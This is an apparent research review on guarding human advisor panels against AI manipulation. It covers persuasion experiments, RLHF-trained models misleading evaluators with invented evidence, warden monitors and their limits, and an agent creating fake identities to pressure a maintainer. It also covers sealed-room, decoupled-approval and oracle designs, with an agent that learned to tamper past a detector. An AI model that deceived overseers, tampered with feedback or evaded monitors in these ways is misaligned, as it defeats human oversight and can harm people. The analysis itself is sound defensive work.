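A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Its advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological categories, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. When the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it, which again points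 to the volume of information as the source of its advantage.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

Similar average rates of persuasion across groups suggest a shared susceptibility, but they don't prove that the same messages fool the same people. Suppose five advisors all start out against a proposal, and each has a 48 percent chance of being won over. The AI wins over all five 2.5 percent of the time if their reactions are independent, but 48 percent of the time if they always react to a message in the same way. The average for each advisor, or for any group of similar people, is 48 percent in both cases.

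Researchers could test for overlap in errors directly by showing a group of people the same messages and recording who falls for which. In these experiments, each participant had a separate conversation, so the researchers could not make that comparison.

Some results give reason to choose advisors from different places. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The model's influence differed between countries and between the topics of public policy, finance and health. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found large differences between studies. But these results are also averages, so a group that is harder to persuade overall may still fall for the same strongest messages as everyone else.

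All of these experiments measured brief encounters. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that more contact does not necessarily mean more influence.

### Evaluators misled by a trained model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied questions with correct answers, so evaluators' mistakes could be identified. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers used it to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to check the results.

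Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false approval rate rose by about 24 percentage points for the answers and 18 points for the programs. Although nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, they had picked up habits such as citing invented evidence and writing code that was hard to check.

The evaluators in the final test had not supplied the training feedback, so the models' misleading behavior carried over to new people. This is some of the best evidence that an attack can work on several advisors, because training for approval favors whatever works on people in general. The experiment does not show how often a single wrong answer would have fooled a whole panel. It also used small models and hurried evaluators, and advisors with more time would probably have caught more of the errors.

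### Choosing advisors with different weaknesses

People with different backgrounds do not reliably make different mistakes, so it would be better to give candidates the same test proposals, some of them harmful, and choose people whose mistakes differ.

Overlap is hard to measure among good advisors because they make so few mistakes. Kohli's estimate of effective votes became stable after about 200 questions, but the AI judges got roughly a third of those wrong. If advisors err on one proposal in a hundred, collecting the same number of errors would take about 6,500 proposals, far more than anyone could read carefully. Testers could save time by using harder cases, especially harmful proposals with persuasive arguments, but they would then measure overlap only on the kinds of attack they had thought of.

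Expert knowledge also helps, even if it doesn't make the panel more varied. An engineer who recognizes a false toxicity figure reduces the chance that all five advisors approve the bacterium, whatever the other four believe.

### Warnings and training

In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) briefly warned some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in participants' views by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no measurable difference.

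Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar effect among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little information. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

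Advisors may gain less from such warnings than these participants did. They would already know that the AI might try to manipulate them, so they may start at about half the usual effect before any new warning. No one could show them a misaligned AI's true instructions either, because its goals might differ from anything its designers wrote down.

Training can do more than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model going through the stages of training. In a study of 274 people, this lowered the odds of being persuaded by an AI by 42 percent compared with watching a video about the history of AI. The AI succeeded less often both when it asked for money without giving a reason and when it asked for donations to a real charity. An advisor who becomes more suspicious of everything will refuse more good proposals as well as more harmful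 ones.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 7,286 participants in total, in which people learned to recognize emotional manipulation but got no better at telling true information from false unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models steered people's choices much more often than expected by chance, even when the persuasion was explicit.

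A warning's effect on a panel depends on which errors it prevents. In the example with a 5 percent common cause, a warning that prevented only the individual errors would barely change the veto rule's rate of false approvals. Each advisor would become more reliable, but the effective number of advisors would fall to one because the remaining errors would all be shared. A low effective number therefore does not always mean that training has failed.

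### An AI assistant that warns the advisor

Designers could give advisors an assistant that watches for manipulation as it happens, instead of warning them once. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. A *warden* is a second language model that reads the conversation and can send the user private advice. It can't block or change the other AI's messages, and the user can ignore its advice.

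Each participant made four decisions with an AI's help:

- which of two candidates to hire
- whether to give a coding assistant access to their files
- which business strategy to present to a board
- which investment fund to choose

In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as gaining access to the user's entire home directory or selling a fund with a high fee. Half the experiment's conditions included a warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash that played the manipulator.

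The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The reduction was 39 percentage points for file access, 45 for investment and 38 for the board presentation, but only 19 for hiring, which was not statistically significant. The manipulator did not do significantly better when it had information about the participant's personality and knowledge, though Wachowiak and colleagues note that the study may have been too small to detect such an effect.

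The warden also sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses for manipulation, which partly explains why an honest AI's success rate fell by 8.6 points. Even a small increase in suspicion can add up under a veto rule. If false alarms lowered each of five independent advisors' approval rate for good proposals from 90 to 81.4 percent, the share approved by all five would fall from 59 to 36 percent.

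Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions in which another language model took the user's place. The manipulator succeeded 34.7 percent of the time without a warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator. Simply telling the simulated user to be skeptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, but not as well as the best ones.

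These results look more hopeful than Christiano's view that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Christiano considers an attacker that writes many messages and sends the one it predicts is most likely to work. A defender with the same abilities can make the same prediction, but a weaker one may not be able to.

The manipulator the wardens faced was an ordinary language model with a hidden goal, and it had no chance to practice against them. An AI that could predict a warden's reactions would be a harder test, because it would send only messages that the warden was likely to miss.

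Even an equally capable defender has a disadvantage, because it never sees the messages that the attacker discarded. It may recognize that a message is persuasive without knowing whether the attacker chose it for that reason or it is simply a good argument. Christiano expects the difference to show after several messages, as the errors they cause are consistently in the same direction. That would be too late if the first successful message led to an irreversible release. In discussion with Christiano, the researcher Wei Dai argued that the person and the assistant may both fail to notice that an argument is wrong when it concerns a philosophical question, such as what people ought to value.

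A single warden for the whole panel would also become a new common cause of failure. The study's fall from 65.4 to 30.4 percent is what we would see if the warden stopped 54 percent of attacks and had no effect on the rest. Suppose that is how it works, and that the five advisors otherwise react independently. An attack would then persuade all five advisors 5.6 percent of the time with one shared warden, about 21 times as often as with five independent wardens (0.26 percent). The shared warden's errors would affect everyone, since all five advisors would go unwarned about any attack it missed and would receive the same false alarms. If the warden were corrupted, it could also reassure all five about a harmful proposal.

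Giving each advisor a different warden would help only to the extent that the wardens made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. It would make sense to avoid wardens related to the AI they are watching. But five of Kohli's judges were worth only about two independent votes on average, and five wardens' errors may overlap just as much.

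## How advisors affect one another through discussion and shared responsibility

A single error can reach all five advisors through a shared warden, or it can spread among them if they talk before they vote. Suppose the case for releasing the bacterium rests on a toxicity test in fresh water, and only Ana notices that the oil is at sea. In a discussion, Ana can tell the other four. But Ben, who found the AI's argument convincing, can also repeat it in his own words, and the others may trust a colleague more than they trust the AI.

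Whether discussion helps depends on who tends to win it and on the voting rule. The table shows how often a panel of five approves the harmful release when the earlier argument has an independent 60 percent chance of persuading each advisor.

| | Majority rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 68% | 8% |
| Anyone who sees the flaw convinces the rest | 8% | 8% |
| The smaller side gives in to the larger | 68% | 68% |

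Under majority rule, discussion could prevent most of the false approvals. Under a veto rule, an advisor who sees the flaw can block the release alone, so discussion mainly creates a risk that the others will talk her out of it. It still helps when two advisors can find the flaw only by combining what they know.

Discussion can still make a veto rule more usable. In the earlier example, a panel of five advisors who each had a veto refused 41 percent of good releases. If discussion led mistaken minorities to give in to the majority, the panel would refuse less than 1 percent.

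### Why discussion helped some crowds and not others

Two well-known experiments on group estimates seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people to estimate numbers such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006. Participants answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing new for the rest.

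Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers made participants' estimates more alike but no more accurate. As the range of estimates narrowed, the true value fell closer to its edge, so the group became a worse guide for an outsider. Participants also grew more confident as their answers converged. If five advisors confidently agreed after seeing one another's answers, a designer could easily mistake this effect for strong evidence.

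Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, found that discussion improved estimates in an experiment with 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone could revise their own estimates. In the main analysis, which used the 280 groups with complete data, the average of the answers from just four groups had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. On the questions that the groups had not discussed, a second try improved the crowd's average by less than 3 percent.

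The most likely explanation for the difference is that people in Buenos Aires could give reasons, while those in the earlier experiment saw only numbers. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of how they had reached agreement. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had suspected that the earlier result occurred because participants saw no reasons or were not paid for the group's accuracy. They let groups of eight to ten students discuss each question online for 90 seconds. Individual estimates improved significantly on 12 of 16 questions, whether the students earned money for their own accuracy or for the group's. Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any question. Because discussion helped under both payment schemes, payment is an unlikely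 explanation, although the experiment had no condition in which students saw numbers without reasons.

The two experiments also measured different things. In Buenos Aires, as in the earlier study, answers within each group became more alike. But the groups' answers moved further apart, so their errors partly canceled out when the researchers averaged across groups. One or two group answers were no better than the average of five or ten independent first guesses, and the advantage began with three groups. A panel of five advisors who all talk to each other is only one group, so fifteen advisors in three groups that never meet would be closer to the arrangement that worked.

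*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation, based on four experiments with 2,885 people. Discussion usually gives some members more influence than others. This tends to make the group's estimate more accurate when a few wild guesses would otherwise distort the average, and less accurate when there are none. A yes-or-no vote can't contain a wild guess, so advisors voting on a release would probably not get this benefit.

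Nobody was trying to deceive the participants in these studies. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where people can easily judge whether an answer is right and have no reason to vote strategically. If an AI has already biased most of a panel, discussion may strengthen the bias. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that people in a biased crowd who see the common answers move towards them, and so end up agreeing on a value that may be far from the truth. Giving more weight to people who resist such influence can help if they resist because they know more, but the most stubborn member of a panel of advisors could be the one the AI has corrupted.

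### Secret votes, second votes and the Delphi method

The simplest safeguard is a secret vote before the advisors learn anything about each other's views. It stops Ben from passing on the AI's argument and a junior advisor from copying a senior one. But under majority rule, it also wastes Ana's discovery, because she can't tell anyone about it.

A panel can keep both benefits by voting in secret, discussing the proposal, and then voting in secret again. If a proposal needs enough approvals in both votes, discussion can stop a release but can never cause one. If any advisor can veto the proposal in either vote, the five advisors in the example would approve the harmful release at most 8 percent of the time, however badly the discussion went. But they would also refuse at least 41 percent of good releases, even if the discussion settled every doubt. As with an ordinary veto, this trade-off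 is worthwhile only for irreversible decisions that can safely wait. For other decisions, the first vote is still worth recording, so that someone can ask advisors who changed their minds why they did.

The *Delphi method*, which Dalkey and Helmer proposed in 1963, replaces open discussion with anonymous written rounds. Gürçay and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Each member makes a judgment alone and writes down the reasons.
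2. A moderator passes the judgments and reasons to all members without names.
3. Members reconsider and may revise their judgments.
4. The moderator repeats the process until the group agrees.

Anonymity reduces social pressure, and the written reasons let members learn from each other. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups usually did better than both people working separately and groups in ordinary discussion.

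The method would need some changes for a panel that an AI may be trying to manipulate. Repeating the rounds until everyone agrees puts pressure on the last objector, so the panel should stop after a fixed number of rounds and accept disagreement. The moderator chooses which reasons to pass on, which affects every advisor at once, so the AI or a related assistant would be a poor choice of moderator. Anonymity doesn't remove the original problem, because if Ben presents the AI's argument as his own reason, the others receive it as the view of an unnamed colleague.

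### People judging debates between AIs

Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion with people who were judging an AI's arguments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants chose a statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for a true or false statement, and participants could question it.

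The researchers instructed each debater to win for its assigned side and never concede, so one debater in each pair was always defending a falsehood. But they had neither trained the debaters to persuade these judges nor told them what the judges already believed. The debaters were also not trying to persuade a whole panel or get a harmful action approved.

The paper reports 507 human decisions, but the sizes of its five conditions add up to 493. Two of those sizes have to be worked out from percentages. The last two rows of the table reuse answers from people in other conditions.

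| Condition | People | Right at first | Right after the AI's arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
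| Majority vote of three | 216 | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | the same 216 | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three afterwards and combined their answers, so the participants never voted as groups. Votes weighted by confidence had the highest final accuracy, rising from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. That rise measures the effect of reading the debate, because both figures are for weighted votes. Weighting gave the right result in two more groups than a plain majority did, both before and after the debate. Only the debate condition and the two voting methods showed statistically significant improvements.

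Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four participants exchanged typed messages for three to ten minutes, while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Seven people gave up a right answer and six gave up a wrong one. Participants' average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale, much as it did when people saw each other's estimates in the 2011 experiment.

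The groups in Buenos Aires gained more from one minute of discussion, perhaps because each member knew something the others didn't, while these judges had all just read the same debate on an unfamiliar topic. Five advisors who have all read the same proposal from an AI would be in much the same position as the judges, unless some brought their own expertise or evidence.

Consultancy is the closest of these conditions to an AI that proposes a release and argues for it. It produced the largest rise in confidence of any single-judge condition, from 57 to 73, without making people more accurate. Weighting votes by confidence is therefore risky when only the AI has presented a case. Confidence was more informative among people who had read a debate. Their accuracy was 61 percent overall, but 75 percent among those who reported a confidence of at least 85. Hearing an opposing case seems to have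 helped these participants more than talking to each other did, so a panel might do better to spend its time finding someone to argue against the proposal.

### AI judges that give in to the majority

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, each instructed to hold either a correct or an incorrect belief about the topic. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion.

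Judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The rates were 25.8 and 17.7 percent in panels of three, and 16.5 and 8.6 percent in panels of seven, although the paper's tests don't show that this difference was statistically significant. In the earlier example of the bacterium, if five judges voted under a veto rule and a lone objector gave way a quarter of the time, they would approve 14 percent of harmful releases instead of 8 percent.

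Panels that mixed models did better. In mixed panels of seven, wrong minorities changed their answers 27.8 percent of the time and right ones only 11.1 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The judges' instructions also gave them different demographic descriptions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the descriptions.

Designers who used AI agents to rehearse a panel's discussion would probably overestimate how often human advisors end up agreeing. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 percent reached full agreement. The AI versions of those groups did so 85 percent of the time in the model's chat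 mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode. On a reworded puzzle, 74 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

### Relying on someone else to check

Advisors can make one another less careful even if they never communicate. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiments, people were less likely to help in an emergency if they believed that others had also noticed it. Groups that work together can have a similar problem. About a fifth of the people in Shao's human groups never posted a message, although they may have had other reasons for staying silent. Neither finding shows how much less carefully an advisor reads a proposal when four others are reading it too.

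Even a moderate loss of care could cancel the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose an advisor wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful proposals when working alone, but 25 percent when four colleagues are also checking. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five approves about 10 percent of harmful proposals, the same as one advisor working alone. If any one advisor could veto a proposal, only 0.1 percent would get through. But if all five skip the same tedious appendix because they expect someone else to read it, the veto won't catch a flaw there.

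*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to meet both targets. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All nine used the same model.

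The team's program was often much less safe. With Claude Mythos Preview, its detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they discovered this. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap across all the models. They explained less in a second task, a news recommender, where the gap was also smaller.

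Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding more checking did not reliably help. They tried having agents review each other's work, in some cases with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the finished program and able to change any part of it, worked better. Having a lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points, or 32 if the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. The document alone added 15 points, apparently by making the coders' decisions more cautious, since they tested no more than before.

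The experiments used only Claude models, and each coder worked on one part of a program. Advisors who all judge the whole proposal may be less inclined to leave a problem to someone else. Still, a panel could adopt the remedy with little extra work by making one advisor responsible for tracing the proposal's main claims to their sources. This lead advisor should be able to block a release but not to approve one alone.

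A named lead also gives the AI an obvious person to persuade, which is a greater risk if the other four read less carefully because the lead is checking. Choosing the lead by lot after the AI has submitted its proposal would keep the AI from tailoring its argument to that person. To keep the others reading carefully, the panel could ask each advisor to write down the proposal's weakest point before the first vote and before anyone learns who the lead is.

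## Keeping advisors away from the AI's other outputs

Sequestration is meant to remove outside influences on advisors, such as what the AI told them earlier or what they read in the news, so that they have only the proposal to judge. A secret first vote stops advisors from swaying one another, but it doesn't remove these influences.

Outside influence can weaken every member of a panel at once. Suppose a year of friendly contact with the AI, or a run of favorable press coverage, raises each advisor's chance of approving a harmful release from 10 to 30 percent. Even if their errors remain otherwise independent, a panel of five that decides by majority would approve the release 16 percent of the time instead of 0.86 percent. If any member can veto the release, the approval rate rises from 0.001 to 0.24 percent.

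### How an AI can reach an advisor

The AI can influence advisors most directly through earlier conversations. If they use the same AI for everyday work, it can learn which arguments each finds convincing and build trust. It can also repeatedly mention in passing that freshwater toxicity tests are a good guide to what happens at sea. When the proposal later relies on that claim, the advisors may think they have always known it.

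An AI that acts in the world can also change the situation the advisors have to judge. If it manages the clean-up schedule, it can delay the skimming boats until the bacterium looks like the only option left. Kosoy's formal models represent manipulation this way.

The third channel through which the AI can reach advisors is other people. The AI might persuade a respected marine biologist, who then recommends the release to the advisors in good faith. It can also invent people, so voices that seem independent may all come from one AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent created several fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

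Finally, the AI could reach advisors through news articles, social media posts and search results. It doesn't need to know who they are, since a story that reaches the whole public will reach them too.

Designers can physically block a channel through which the AI could influence advisors, or they can remove the AI's reason to use it, for example by ensuring that it gains nothing from a press campaign. The second approach is attractive because nobody can list every way a clever AI might influence a person.

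### An operator and an AI in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine both approaches. Their agent is *myopic*, meaning that it tries to maximize reward only within the current episode, and it runs on a computer in a sealed room. An episode goes like this:

1. A human operator enters the room, starts the episode, and the door locks.
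2. The AI prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives each message a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of exchanges. If the operator presses the button to leave early, the AI receives zero for all the remaining exchanges before the door opens.
4. The operator leaves, and nothing more happens until an operator comes back and starts a new episode.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it.

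Every reward for an episode is fixed before anything the AI has written can affect the outside world, so the AI gains nothing by having the operator bribe an official or plant a news story. It also has no reason to win the operator's trust for later episodes, because later rewards don't count. Trust could still build up as a side effect if the flattery that earns a reward in one episode makes the operator less critical in later ones.

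The AI also has to learn from experience that outside events can't affect its reward. The rewards the operator enters are stored as numbers in the computer's memory. An AI might suppose that its reward is the stored number rather than the one the operator entered. It could then try to trick the operator into starting some outside process that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well.

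Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favor models of the world that use little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten extra units starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Tracking only the room should take less memory than tracking the outside world as well, so the AI should come to prefer models in which the outside world stands still until the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the memory requirements do differ in this way, the AI will probably end up using only models in which outside events can't raise its reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

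The theorem covers only the AI's eventual behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, so it is a theoretical design for others to approximate.

The design doesn't protect the operator inside the room from manipulation through the item being judged. The AI's reward depends on the operator's opinion, so it has an incentive to be convincing, and being correct helps only as far as the operator can tell the difference. If the AI convinces the operator that the bacterium is safe, it gets its reward even if the release later ruins the coast. The design also cuts the operator off from colleagues and reference books, which may make manipulation easier.

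Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may deceive the operator but don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. After learning from one faulty proposal, a team can go in to evaluate the next one and ask the AI for the best argument that it will fail. This is reasonable for a research idea or a piece of software, but it doesn't work for a trap, because the bacterium would already be in the sea when the team discovered the fault.

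They take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer mainly that the AI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. Advisors on a panel could follow a similar rule and report only their votes when they leave the room. Otherwise, an advisor who was deceived would repeat the AI's argument to the others.

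Sealing five advisors in separate rooms would remove outside influences they share, but they would all still read the same proposal, so a message that works on everyone would get past a veto.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, suggest two variants that address what happens inside the room. In one, two AIs in the room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The operator then hears a case against each claim, and neither AI can gain by seeking power outside the room to settle the debate in its favor.

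The other variant replaces reward with a test of the operator's predictions. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of an event and states a probability p that it will happen. The AI's score is log(p) if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the operator says 90 percent, the AI scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so misleading the operator lowers the AI's score on average. This discourages manipulation by the item itself, as long as the outcome eventually becomes known. But nobody can find out whether the bacterium would kill the shellfish on this coast without releasing it.

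### Judging one action while taking another

The AI may be manipulating the operator in the sealed room through the same messages the operator scores. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate what the AI does from what the person scores. Their example is a personal assistant trained on its user's reported satisfaction. It might learn to change the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, because that also raises the ratings.

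The method builds on the decoupled feedback of Everitt and colleagues, in which the household robot could ask in the kitchen about the shower. Here the feedback is about the agent's present situation but concerns an action that it may not have taken. A supervisor gives each action an *approval* score, which is meant to reflect all its long-term consequences. The agent therefore doesn't need to plan ahead and simply learns to prefer actions with high approval. At every step, training does the following:

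1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to take and one to ask about.
3. It takes the first action, which may affect the supervisor or the equipment that records the feedback.
4. The supervisor scores the second action, called the *query*.
5. The training algorithm makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on its score. The score has no direct effect on the action that the agent took.

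Suppose the assistant can either help the user or flatter them. The user's true score would be 1 for help and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts the user in such a good mood that they add 10 points to whatever they score next. With ordinary feedback, flattery scores 10 and help scores 1, so the assistant learns to flatter.

Suppose that, under decoupled approval, the assistant currently chooses each action half the time. Whichever action the query is about, there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant has just flattered the user, which adds 5 points on average. A query about helping then scores 6 and a query about flattery scores 5, so helping scores one point higher, as it would without tampering.

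The general proof has the same form. Write δ(k) for the true approval of query k, and c for the distortion caused by the action taken. The average update to the policy π is

E[(δ(k) + c) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)],

where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The distortion separates out because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, since a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and any gain for some actions is a loss for others. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update, although it can make individual updates noisier.

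Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise its score by pushing them. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

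| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
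| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from training agents on immediate approval, without decoupling. These agents didn't go looking for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced the remaining tampering by half to two thirds. The better decoupled agent disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, the same rate as an agent that had nothing to gain from moving them and presumably did so by accident.

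The tampering detector's results are a reason for caution about relying on an AI assistant to spot manipulation. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, and a person would find it harder to judge actions that the agent hasn't taken. The proof also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because of what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which specifically raise the scores of queries about those same actions.

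For example, the assistant might recommend an expensive subscription and give a speech about why expensive subscriptions are best. Suppose the recommendation's true approval is one point below that of the honest alternative, but hearing the speech adds 10 points to the user's score for that recommendation and no other. If the assistant makes the recommendation with probability q, the score the user gives when asked about it rises by 10q points on average. Training then makes the recommendation less likely if q is below 10 percent and more likely if q is above that. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

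Decoupling gives no protection if the wording of the query itself persuades the supervisor. The distortion then comes with the query whatever action the agent took, so a persuasive description of a bad action raises that action's score just as it would in ordinary training.

The method is also unsuitable for traps, because nobody reviews the action the agent takes. While the supervisor is scoring a plan to skim the oil, the agent may be releasing the bacterium. Uesato and colleagues compare their method with a slower one in which the supervisor scores each action before the agent takes it and can veto it. A panel that reviews proposals in advance already works this way, so the release can't influence the vote on it, although the AI's earlier actions still can.

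### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Neither the sealed room nor decoupled approval gives the AI a reason to keep manipulation out of the proposal. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a design that does. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. Even if it has no other way to act, it may be able to phrase an answer so that the reader gives it more power. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

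1. People ask a question about something measurable, such as how many kilometers of coast the oil will reach within a month.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. Usually, the system then shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and people read the answer afterwards.
4. Occasionally and at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure*. An automatic process waits a month, measures the coast, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

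When an answer is erased unread, a suitable reward is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. The oracle maximizes this by giving the value it expects F to have, on average, if nobody sees the answer. If someone does read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them to release it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

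The design also removes any reason to make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if nobody saw the prediction, but 70 percent of its basic profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure if the prediction became public. A company with a basic profit of 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw but not for public ones.

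That remaining error is a drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would learn to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that figure makes it come true. In more complicated situations, several figures could be self-fulfilling, and the oracle's choice among them would partly decide what happened.

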